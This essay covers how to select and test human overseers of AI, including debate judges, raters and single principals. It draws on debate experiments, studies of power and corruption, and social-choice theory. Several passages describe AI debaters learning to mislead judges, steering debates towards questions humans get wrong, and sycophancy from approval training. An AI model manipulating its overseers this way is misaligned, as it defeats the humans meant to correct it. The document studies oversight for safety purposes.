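A full debate gives the judge more help than a chat or a list of things to look up, but early experiments with debate had mixed results. According to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), short debates didn't help people answer questions about a long text, but longer ones did when the debaters could read the text and the judge couldn't.

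Real judges usually have opinions already. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people and chose 68, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that cloth masks block airborne particles less well than surgical masks. They recorded a first opinion, then either watched two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides or heard one copy argue for a single side, which was the wrong side half the time. They could ask questions in both kinds of session, and there were 448 sessions of each.

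Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with the single adviser barely changed, going from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Both groups gained about seven points from debate. The adviser hurt people with mainstream views most, lowering their accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 percent. They abandoned a correct answer in 22.9 percent of their sessions with an adviser, compared with 8.6 percent of their debates.

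Comparing debate with an adviser who is wrong half the time favors debate, since judges who hear both sides will usually do better than judges who hear only the wrong one. The judges' improvement over their own first opinions is better evidence that debate helps. But the judges had been screened several times, so their scores may not be typical of the public.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people recruited online on ten scientific and technical subjects the public knows little about. They arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the subject. Each person in the main debate condition read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser again failed to help. The pooled verdicts of several judges were more accurate still, which is relevant to choosing between individuals and committees.

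A rise of 16 points is large, but many of these judges had started with false beliefs, and they finished only modestly above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts check them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative styles of argument moved human verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. Judges who recognised which side was using them were less likely to be swayed.

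These experiments don't show that people are above Irving and Askell's threshold. The debaters were general-purpose models told to argue a side, and nobody had trained them to beat these particular judges. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average performance, not the worst a hostile debater could do. The experiments are also better evidence about debate than about individual judges. Someone who judges one debate correctly may be a good judge or just lucky. Rahman's participants judged about nine debates each, which is still far too few to identify the best judges.

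### What a test could measure

A developer choosing between candidates could measure their accuracy, calibration, knowledge of the subject, and readiness to change their minds for good reasons.

The obvious way to test a judge is to measure their accuracy on questions with known answers. But Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a judge who believes whatever the AI says can score very well. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90 percent of the time. A judge who always agreed with it would be more than 90 percent accurate while providing no oversight.

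Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much better an AI system does with a judge when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for a false one. Let *p* be the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after hearing a system argue for it, and *q* the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after hearing a system argue for that instead. The score is log *p* − log *q*. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything has *p* = *q* = 1 and scores zero. The researchers designed the score to compare methods of oversight, but a developer could also use it to compare people, provided that each candidate hears systems argue for false answers as often as for true ones.

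A test of readiness to revise should likewise consider whether the new view is better, because changing one's mind is only a virtue when it is. Rahman and colleagues' figures show that a simple measure of open-mindedness could mislead. When a lone adviser correctly challenged a judge's first answer, judges with mainstream views gave way 77.5 percent of the time and sceptics 72.1 percent. When the challenge was wrong, the mainstream group gave way 60.5 percent of the time and the sceptics 39.1 percent. The mainstream group changed their minds more readily, but the sceptics were better at telling good challenges from bad ones. They gave way to correct challenges 33 percentage points more often than to wrong ones, compared with 17 points for the mainstream group. Each percentage comes from between 40 and 76 sessions, so chance may account for some of the difference between the groups.

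A judge is well calibrated if, among the verdicts she gives with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent are right. A common test is the Brier score, the average squared difference between her stated confidence and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Rahman's judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Even after debates, their confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant 50 percent, mainly because they were overconfident when very sure.

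Confidence can still help a developer decide which verdicts to use. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges were correct in 61.3 percent of all verdicts after a debate, and in 75.0 percent of those they gave with at least 85 percent confidence. A developer can apply this filter without knowing the right answers, but it would have discarded almost three quarters of the verdicts. Using it in training would also be risky, because it would reward debaters for making judges feel certain. In Rahman's study, when mainstream judges began and ended with the wrong answer, a single adviser raised their confidence by about twice as much as debate did. Good calibration also isn't always a sign of good judgement. In Recchia's chat experiment, people who didn't see both arguments were better calibrated than those who did, apparently because they trusted a model that was usually right.

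Background and general reasoning ability have so far only weakly predicted how well a person judges. Recchia and colleagues gave participants in the chat experiment four tests after the main task. Accuracy correlated with skill with numbers (0.25) and skill with syllogisms (0.15), but not significantly with a test of resisting tempting wrong answers or a logic puzzle. A correlation of 0.25 means the test accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in accuracy scores. The true relationship may be stronger, because a score based on only four questions depends heavily on luck.

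In the longer experiment, professional experience in medicine or law and having learned an artificial language made no significant difference. This result doesn't justify a developer ignoring expertise, because only 16 of the 116 people reported medical experience and 10 reported legal experience, and most of the 48 questions lay outside any one person's field. A surgeon's advantage on questions about surgery could easily disappear in an average that includes questions about Lojban. Holding the right general beliefs didn't make up for a lack of knowledge. Before their debates, Rahman's mainstream judges assessed 64.2 percent of specific claims correctly and the sceptics 62.0 percent.

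We can learn little from these experiments about whether training improves people's judgment. Recchia and colleagues taught everyone in the chat experiment the questioning techniques that earlier participants had recommended, so they had no untrained group for comparison. The trained participants still did worse than the model alone.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All these measurements require questions with known answers, but developers want judges for questions whose answers aren't known. As Irving and Askell explain, a developer with a reliable source of answers could train the AI on those answers directly. They therefore recommend starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge doesn't. The false answer must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. Someone who passes has shown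 that they can judge such questions, but the developer must still assume that the skill carries over to questions no human can answer.

Researchers could test part of this assumption by choosing the best judges on medical questions and seeing whether they also do best on legal ones. In a related test, Carro and colleagues checked whether people who had read a debate did better on a different question about the same subject. These readers answered correctly 58.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. But this measures what people learned from the debate, and someone can judge arguments well without remembering much about their subject.

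Irving and Askell also considered choosing judges by how often they agree with other judges, with people who had more time, or with experts. A developer would need questions with known answers to test whether such a filter works, but could then use it on questions without them. If most people make the same mistake, though, selecting those who agree with the majority removes the people who got it right.

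*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) expresses the problem mathematically. Let *H* be a human who answers a question *x*, perhaps differently on another day. Let *μ* (mu) be a probability distribution over questions, meaning how likely each one is to come up. Irving assumes that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* (epsilon) of questions drawn from *μ*, but that nobody knows which ones.

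Debate can be unsafe even when *ε* is small, because debaters influence which questions reach the human. In this model, a debate breaks a large question into smaller ones until it reaches questions that the human answers. Suppose *ε* is 1 percent and there are a million equally likely questions, so the human is wrong on up to 10,000. If a debate ends in 20 questions for the human, all 20 could come from those 10,000. The human would then get all 20 wrong, despite being 99 percent accurate on the questions people normally ask. Debaters could drift towards such questions in training simply because dishonest arguments win there.

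Irving proposes accepting an argument only if it survives this many errors. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may pick questions that make up at most a fraction *ε* of *μ* and change the human's answers to them however he likes. With ideal debaters, Alice can win only if her case holds up no matter which small set of answers Bob changes. An argument that depends on a single human judgement would usually fail, but one with many independent lines of support could succeed.

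Bob can't list every question whose answer he wants to change, because the list would be far too long. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, whenever a question comes up, whether to change the answer. The developer can test the copy on questions drawn from *μ* to check that it doesn't change answers too often. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, which Irving thinks could be very hard.

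The method also depends on whether *μ* describes the questions that people normally receive or those that reach the human once the debaters have learned to play well. The two could be very different. Developers can observe the questions that trained debaters produce, so these are better for testing judges, but the error rate on them remains an assumption. A test done before training may also be out of date afterwards.

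Wei Dai, a commenter on Irving's post, asked how anyone could choose *ε*. Irving wanted assumptions about humans that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no true answers to compare with the human's. Wei Dai also doubted that true statements would always survive Bob's changes. Suppose the human is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Bob can change every answer relevant to that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers. Alice then loses even if she is right, unless she can prove her case without the oracle.

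Irving offered two ways to set *ε*. In some cases, developers can pay for more accurate answers, for example from teams with more expertise and time, and compare an ordinary judge's answers with those. This requires knowing *μ*, which Irving conceded is hard. Alternatively, developers can set *ε* by what is practical, an option Irving said "isn't amazing". They raise it until the system can no longer make progress on its task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little.

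Comparing judges with a better-resourced team is the more informative of the two methods, though it misses any mistake that the team shares with the judge. It also takes a lot of work when the error rate has to be very low. Someone who makes no mistakes on 300 randomly drawn questions could still have a true error rate of about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 questions, or 1,000 hours of work per candidate at the 20 minutes per question that Recchia's freelancers spent. Setting *ε* by what is practical avoids this work, but it only shows how many errors the system can tolerate while remaining useful, and the judge may make more than that.

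Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected to treating human error so simply. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. A developer who tests someone in quiet conditions may therefore underestimate that person's error rate at the end of a long shift, facing a debater that has learned to mislead them.

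## Integrity and the effects of power

A person who judges accurately can still be a bad overseer. She might see that an AI system's plan is dangerous and approve it anyway, because she owns shares in the company or someone has threatened her family. Testing her on questions with known answers wouldn't expose this, since she would want to answer them correctly.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

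*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) divides trustworthiness into three parts, and researchers who study trust at work often use this division. *Ability* is skill in a particular field. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit in it. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. Someone who consistently puts making money above all else therefore lacks integrity according to anyone who rejects that principle.

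A person can have any of these without the others. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee looking for a mentor. A senior manager may know the company well and deal honestly with everyone but feel no attachment to her. If she tells him about her mistakes, he may use the information to help the company at her expense. A kind mentor who knows little about the company could also harm her career by telling the wrong people about her mistakes.

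Benevolence is harder to define for an overseer than for a mentor, because people other than those who appoint her also depend on her. An employee who approves a risky release out of loyalty is benevolent towards her employer, but perhaps not towards the public. A developer that wants benevolent overseers therefore has to decide whom they should be benevolent towards.

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions whether or not you can monitor or control them. They distinguish it from cooperation because people may cooperate without trust, for example when a powerful manager would punish any cheating. If staff regularly check a rater's work, she may behave well only because she expects to be punished for cheating. If so, her good record is weak evidence of how she would behave in a job where nobody checks.

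It therefore also makes sense to ask whether a potential overseer would behave the same way once she had power, and whether she could resist bribery, threats and flattery. Both are arguably part of integrity, but ordinary hiring rarely tests them. Flattery is a particular problem because training on human approval tends to make models sycophantic, so the flattery can come from the AI system itself.

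### Giving people power at random

People who were already corrupt may have sought power, so scandals among the powerful don't prove that power corrupts. To separate the two explanations, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people power at random and paid them according to how they used it.

Their first experiment involved 478 business students in Switzerland, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader divided points between themselves and one or three anonymous followers, who were in the same room and had no say. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A generous option gave the leader 10 fewer points and the followers more. A selfish option gave the leader 50 extra points and took 60 from the followers in total. Some leaders also had a very selfish option, which gave them 150 extra points and took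 180 from the followers. Leaders with more followers or more options counted as having more power.

In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later ran the same game with students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows the share of leaders who chose a selfish or very selfish option. The first results column gives estimates from a statistical model, and the second gives simple proportions.

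| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In both experiments, leaders with the extra option behaved more selfishly. But this option also tripled what a leader could gain by being selfish, so temptation may explain the result as much as power does. An overseer with more power will usually face more temptation too, since outsiders will offer larger bribes to someone who can do more for them.

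Having more followers made leaders more selfish only in the first experiment, and even there power may not be the explanation. When a leader took the 50 extra points, a single follower lost 60, while three followers lost only 20 each. Leaders may have found it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one. If so, the result is worrying for AI oversight, where a bad decision can harm many millions of people very slightly each.

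Another reason the later experiment is only a partial replication is that the effect of the extra option was statistically significant only when Giurge and colleagues excluded 14 leaders whose sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. They suggest that leaders may hold back when they can tell who their followers are. Leaders with three followers also scored about 7 points lower on a test of principled moral reasoning, on which the average was 39, but they didn't make more selfish choices overall.

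### Breaking one's own rule

Bendahan's second experiment is closer to the case of an overseer who has promised to act responsibly. Before anyone became a leader, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader would do. Only 3 percent picked the selfish option, and everyone learned the result. Then 168 leaders each made 15 decisions, in three stages of five. In the second stage, 72 of them received two more followers, and in the third they could also choose the very selfish option. The other 96 kept the same number of followers and the same options throughout.

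Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47 percent of those without extra power never chose a selfish option in the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those with extra power. Part of this gap may predate the extra power, because the leaders who received it were already a little more selfish in the first stage. But their estimated probability of choosing selfishly all five times in a stage rose from 20 percent to 25 and then 39 percent, while for the other leaders it stayed at about 14 percent.

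Even without extra power, more than half of the leaders broke the rule they had stated earlier. Asking candidates in an interview how a responsible overseer would behave would therefore probably reveal little. A personality questionnaire was somewhat more informative. Leaders who scored high on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but power then corrupted them about as much as it corrupted the others. A trial period with little power could mislead a developer in the same way, because it could show who behaves well now but not how they would change with more power.

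Power increased selfishness more than twice as much in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that narcissism, particularly a sense of entitlement, might explain the connection. This difference would still be a poor reason to screen overseers by their hormones, since power made leaders with low testosterone more selfish too.

### Does a strong moral identity protect people?

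Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured people's "moral identity", meaning how important traits such as caring, fairness and generosity were to their sense of self. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, they had 102 undergraduates write about either a time when they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win.

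Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among students who had recalled having power, those with a weak moral identity took 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern. More assertive people were more likely to admit having cheated their employer in the past week if their moral identity was weak, and less likely if it was strong. DeCelles and colleagues explain that feeling powerful makes people with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of a decision and makes others less aware of it.

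If this is right, a developer could look for people whom power improves. But remembering power for a few minutes is quite different from having it. Bendahan and colleagues object that participants in such exercises may also guess what the researchers expect, and that the stakes are usually low. *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) found that the effects depend on how easily people recall the memory, which could make them hard to replicate. Nobody seems to have tried to replicate the undergraduate experiment directly.

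Related findings have not held up well. A well-known set of studies from 2012 reported that people of high social status behave less ethically. *Social status and unethical behavior* describes two large, preregistered replications of the field studies in that set, and neither found this effect. Status isn't the same as power, so these failures don't refute Bendahan's results, but they are a reason to be careful with general claims that elites are corrupt.

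Bendahan's experiments are better evidence than DeCelles's of how overseers would behave, because the leaders had real control over other people's money. But these leaders were students dividing modest sums anonymously, with no risk of punishment. Overseers might behave much better if their decisions are on record, or worse if they can escape punishment altogether. The experiments also didn't expose anyone to threats or to an adviser skilled at flattery.

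### Malevolent people and why tests miss them

Most of the students were presumably ordinary people who gave in to temptation. A different danger comes from people who are unusually callous or cruel to begin with. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, focus on four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality.
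- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration.
- Psychopathy: boldness, callousness and impulsiveness, without empathy or guilt.
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

All four are matters of degree. Mild forms are common. Many people flatter their bosses or enjoy an opponent's embarrassment, but very few would enjoy watching torture or would kill a former friend to keep power. It is hard to say how few, because the most dangerous people have good reason to hide.

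Psychologists know most about callous people who failed to hide it. According to Althaus and Baumann, people generally receive a diagnosis only after their behaviour causes severe problems or a court sends them to therapy. A callous person with good self-control avoids both. The most common checklist for psychopathy has 20 items in two groups, one covering cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covering impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. Someone who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, but gets a lower total score. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes a German comparison with the same problem. It found that 76 prisoners convicted of serious white-collar crimes were more narcissistic than 150 managers, but we can't learn from it about criminals who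 are still managers.

Candidates can also cheat. Most tests of these traits are interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent person can work out which answers look good. Asking former colleagues is better, but the candidate may have charmed, bribed or misled them. Althaus and Baumann looked briefly at tests that measure personality through performance, without the candidate knowing which trait is being tested, and found that the few available seem to have low validity. They hope brain imaging may eventually be harder to cheat. But researchers would have to develop it by studying diagnosed people, who differ from the people they most want to find.

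Personal impressions aren't reliable either. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler's sincerity for too long, and Harry Truman had the impression that Stalin would keep his agreements. Each had met the man he misjudged and had strong reasons to get it right.

Even a good test would make many mistakes, because dangerous people are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 9 dangerous candidates and about 50 harmless ones. A developer filling a single important post can turn away 50 harmless people, although it shouldn't tell anyone that they are psychopaths. The dangerous candidates who pass matter more. If half of the dangerous candidates can fake the test, at least five get through instead of one.

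Althaus and Baumann still think better tests are worth developing, including for the human in the loop in alignment schemes such as iterated amplification. They compare the tests to the checks for a top-secret security clearance, which can include interviews with former spouses and neighbours, a review of psychiatric records, and sometimes a polygraph. Few people would accept such checks for an ordinary job. Althaus and Baumann also warn that a government could use the tests to brand its opponents as psychopaths, so whoever runs the screening needs oversight too.

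### Who applies

Economists speak of adverse selection when an offer mostly attracts the people its maker least wants, and the maker can't tell them apart from the rest. A health insurer that charges everyone the same price has this problem, because sick people are the most eager to buy. An organisation that advertises for someone to command a powerful AI system may have the same problem. Althaus and Baumann point out that Machiavellian and narcissistic people often crave power and fame, and their traits may help them win both.

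If 1 percent of the population is dangerous, and dangerous people are five times as likely as others to apply, they will make up nearly 5 percent of the applicants. Their share of those selected could be higher still if they are also good at charming interviewers. A lottery among the whole population would remove the effect of who applies, but it would also give up the chance to choose people who are better than average.

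It is unclear how strong the effect is. Althaus and Baumann say only that people with these traits "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders. They also acknowledge that historians may notice malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm. People who care deeply about the public may be just as eager to apply. A rule that rejected everyone who wants the job would exclude them too, and a schemer could get around it by pretending to be reluctant.

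Adverse selection is probably weak for raters. They mostly want the pay, and comparing chatbot answers gives them little power over anyone. Adverse selection becomes more serious as a role carries more authority.

### Max Harms's five stewards

The alignment researcher Max Harms has written about AI whose main aim is to remain under its principal's control, so that people can always correct it or shut it down. Such a system would do what its principal wants, so its effects would depend almost entirely on who that is. In an online discussion, a commenter asked Harms how anyone could choose suitable people.

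Harms would start the search by asking trusted people how they would approach the problem and whom they would recommend, rather than relying on applicants. Harms would then spend days with the people whose names came up independently, to learn how they had earned their reputations. Harms would prefer older people who had come through intense pressure without changing deeply. They would have to cooperate well and change their minds when faced with good arguments. They should also have little vested interest in the outcome and care about principles, their legacy and the good of the many. Harms would want as much diversity as possible without lowering the standard, because agreement among different kinds of people is more reliable than groupthink.

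These criteria rely more on what people have done than on what they say about themselves, which is sensible given how quickly the leaders in Bendahan's study abandoned their stated principles. However, coping with pressure is different from coping with power. Smithsonian Magazine attributes to Abraham Lincoln the maxim "if you want to test a man's character, give him power." A dissident who endured years in prison without betraying anyone has shown great courage, but may never have held a position they could abuse.

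Choosing overseers for their lack of vested interest has a similar weakness, because the job gives them one. A retired judge with no stake in AI would acquire a very large stake when she took command of the system. Openness to argument can also be dangerous in an overseer who spends her days talking to a highly persuasive AI.

Independent recommendations, like extra raters, help only if the recommenders make different mistakes. A skilled manipulator may fool four recommenders in the same way, so the fourth recommendation adds hardly anything to the first. Harms accepted that the method probably wouldn't work reliably against people trying to manipulate, deceive or pressure the person choosing.

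Harms also liked to picture the world's governments choosing five wise and sane people to govern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and act as "stewards of the future". Having five people offers some protection against a single bad choice. If each had a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 23 percent, but the chance that three or more were, enough to outvote the rest, would be only about 0.1 percent. These figures hold only if the choices are independent. Governments that all favour ambitious, well-connected candidates could easily make the same mistake five times, and one manipulative member might win over two others.

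The commenter pointed out that Harms liked this picture without mentioning any distrust of governments' ability to make the choice. The commenter worried that readers would become too optimistic about alignment, which would make it harder to coordinate a halt to research on more capable AI. Harms agreed that false hope was a risk, and did not expect governments to choose well or leading AI companies to proceed slowly enough. But Harms thought that people need a clear idea of success to achieve it, and said that others had called the same writing too gloomy.

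Both points seem fair. A description of good overseers is useful to anyone who has to appoint them, but it isn't evidence that the people appointing them will follow it. The proposal also shifts the problem from trusting the overseers to trusting whoever chooses them.

### From one rater among many to a single principal

How much an overseer's integrity matters depends on their role. Suppose 1,000 raters compare two answers, one of them harmful, and the honest raters are evenly split. One corrupt rater who always picks the harmful answer raises its share of the votes from 50 to 50.05 percent. In Shapira and colleagues' idealised model of training, even strong optimisation (β = 10) would make the trained AI give the harmful answer only about 50.5 percent of the time.

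With 40 raters, as InstructGPT had, the same person would raise the harmful answer's share to 51.25 percent, and the trained model would give that answer about 62 percent of the time. One dishonest rater could therefore matter in a small team, or on an unusual subject that only a few people rate. But the developer can have others repeat some of her comparisons and remove her data if she is an outlier. For most raters, ability and ordinary supervision matter more than exceptional character.

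A run-time overseer has more power, because a single approval may let an AI system delete a database or send money to a criminal. The developer can limit the damage by requiring a second approval for the most serious actions, so that a briber has to corrupt two people.

With a single principal, nobody else's choices dilute hers. If the system does what she wants, it will act on her greed or cruelty, and the more competent it is, the more effectively it will do so. She may also be able to use the system against anyone who tries to replace her. Althaus and Baumann fear that a malevolent person with control of advanced AI could rule permanently, with nobody left to restrain them. A bad principal may therefore have to be kept out before she takes the job, unlike a bad rater, whom a developer can dismiss after looking at her work.

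## A median or typical person as overseer

Since a bad principal could do so much harm, a developer might prefer someone ordinary, who is neither brilliant nor cruel and has unsurprising views. That raises the LessWrong commenter's question of what scale to use. "The median human" can mean someone close to the middle on every trait we measure, the set of median answers to each question taken separately, or the values that most people share. These definitions rarely pick out the same overseer, and sometimes no real person fits them.

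### A person who is average in everything

Suppose we call people average on a trait if they belong to the middle quarter of the population. If we measure ten traits that vary independently, the chance that someone is average on all ten is 0.25 to the power of 10, or about one in a million. With fifteen traits, about eight people in the world would be average on all of them.

Real traits aren't independent, which makes typical people somewhat less rare. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, checked how much less rare using body measurements of 4,063 US airmen. Daniels picked ten measurements that matter for designing clothes, such as height, chest and sleeve length, and counted a man as average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. For most of the measurements, this included a quarter to a third of the men. 1,055 men were of average height, and 302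 of those also had an average chest. Only 28 men were average on all of the first five measurements, two on the first nine, and none on all ten.

Men who are average in one respect are often average in others, so more men remained after five measurements than the six or so expected if the measurements had been independent, but nearly all were still eliminated by the end. Daniels also looked at 100 further measurements of one of the last two men, and only 62 fell within the middle 40 percent of the population.

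An overseer's relevant traits might include patience, political views, religious belief, trust in machines and attitude to risk. These traits are probably less closely correlated than a man's height and sleeve length, so few people are likely to be average on all of them. A developer could settle for someone who is average on the few that matter most for the job, but the result would then depend on which traits the developer picks. A woman chosen for her average income and politics may still be unusually gullible.

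Being average is not always an advantage in an overseer. About half of all people judge arguments better than the median person does, and if debate only works with judges above some threshold of ability, the median person may fall below it.

### The median answer to each question

A developer could instead ask many people and take the median of their answers. This works well when the answers lie on a single scale. Suppose five people are asked how much an AI agent should be allowed to spend without asking, and they answer $20, $40, $50, $80 and $100. The median is $50 and the mean is $58. If the last person says $1 million instead, the mean jumps to about $200,000, but the median is still $50. Someone who bribes two of the five can't push the median outside the range of the three honest answers.

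If everyone prefers limits closer to their own, $50 would also beat any other limit in a majority vote, because three of the five want at most that much and three want at least that much. Economists call this the median voter theorem. Choosing the median also gives people little reason to exaggerate. The person who wants $80 gains nothing by asking for $1,000, because the median would still be $50.

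These advantages can disappear when people care about different things. Suppose Ana cares only about animals, Ben only about privacy and Chloe only about free speech. Each rates the importance of their own concern as 10 and the other two as 0. The median rating for each concern is 0, so an AI system that followed the median would give no weight to any of them. All three would do better if the developer picked one of them at random, since each would then have a one in three chance of getting what they want.

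Few people care about only one thing, but something similar happens whenever different minorities have different needs. Most chatbot users aren't blind, don't have epilepsy and can type with both hands. The median user therefore needs no special help with sight, epilepsy or typing, although many users need help with at least one.

Taking the median answer to each question can also produce contradictions. For yes-or-no questions, the median answer is the majority's answer. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) discuss a court in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable only if there was a valid contract and his conduct breached it.

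| | Was there a valid contract? | Did his conduct breach it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority inconsistently holds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he isn't liable. The court could avoid this by voting only on the contract and the breach and working out the verdict from those votes, which would make him liable, or by voting only on the verdict, which would find him not liable.

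In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each thinks this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can afford the loss. One employee doubts the danger, another doubts the guard and the third can't afford the loss. Two of the three employees accept each point, so voting on each point separately would approve the purchase, although all three oppose it. Similarly, a developer might ask a panel whether an AI agent's plan is lawful, useful and safe. If the developer counts the votes on each question separately, it could approve a plan that every panel member would reject.

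List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any combination of consistent opinions, treats all voters equally, and decides every question in the same way, looking only at the votes on that question. A court can avoid the contradiction by working out its verdict from the votes on the other two questions, but it then treats the verdict differently from the questions that lead to it.

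Sometimes, though, the median answers do belong to a real person. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) considers people who can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. If the number of people is odd, the person in the middle agrees with the majority about everything, and the majority is consistent because that person is. The three judges can't form such a line because each of them is alone on one of the questions, so all three would have to stand at its two ends.

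A panel might form such a line if its questions all depended on one attitude, such as how cautious an AI agent should be with other people's money. Looking for the median member would then make sense. Such a line is much less likely for a chatbot that answers questions about medicine, religion, war and raising children, because someone who is cautious about medicine may not be cautious about free speech.

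### Values that most people share

People who want a typical overseer may want someone with normal values, who dislikes cruelty, keeps promises and thinks that other people matter. They may not care about measurements or medians.

Each of several values can be common even if few people hold all of them. If 80 percent of people hold each of ten values, and the values are independent, only about 11 percent hold all ten. In practice, people who hold one of these values are probably more likely to hold the others, which would raise that share. But a developer who requires an overseer to hold every majority value may still end up with an unusual person.

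People who share the same values can also rank them differently. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, give an example in which 23 people rank three options. Suppose that the options are to put honesty, kindness or freedom first when they conflict:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honesty | Kindness | Freedom |
| 4 | Honesty | Freedom | Kindness |
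| 9 | Kindness | Freedom | Honesty |
| 4 | Freedom | Honesty | Kindness |
| 2 | Freedom | Kindness | Honesty |

Majorities prefer honesty to kindness, kindness to freedom, and freedom to honesty. Whichever option the developer picks, most people would rather have one of the others. The winner depends on the voting method. The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, and freedom wins with 25 points. Instant runoff eliminates freedom, which has the fewest first places, and honesty then beats kindness by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs disregards the narrowest of the three majorities, which is the one for honesty over kindness, so kindness wins.

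Shared values are therefore more useful for rejecting candidates than for choosing between them. Nearly everyone would agree not to appoint someone who enjoys hurting people. Most candidates would pass that test but still disagree about what an AI system should do when telling the truth would hurt someone.

### What preference training averages

Training a chatbot on comparisons from many raters combines their preferences into one ranking, though developers don't usually look for a median person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method combines preferences by the Borda count. With enough data, and if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the reward model ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win.

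This differs from following the majority. Suppose three raters rank answer A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins 60 percent of its comparisons. B loses narrowly to A but beats C unanimously, so it wins 70 percent and gets the highest reward. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But without C, A would win, so the result depends partly on which answers the developer shows raters.

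Comparisons also reveal little about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps US students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families pay for college. Suppose reading about the grants inconveniences the 80 percent of users who are wealthy by 1 unit each and benefits each of the others by 50 units. Including the information would then benefit users by 9.2 units on average. But 80 percent of comparisons would favour leaving it out, so the chatbot would learn to leave it out.

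Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad this can get. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit users could have had to the average benefit they actually get. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half of what was possible.

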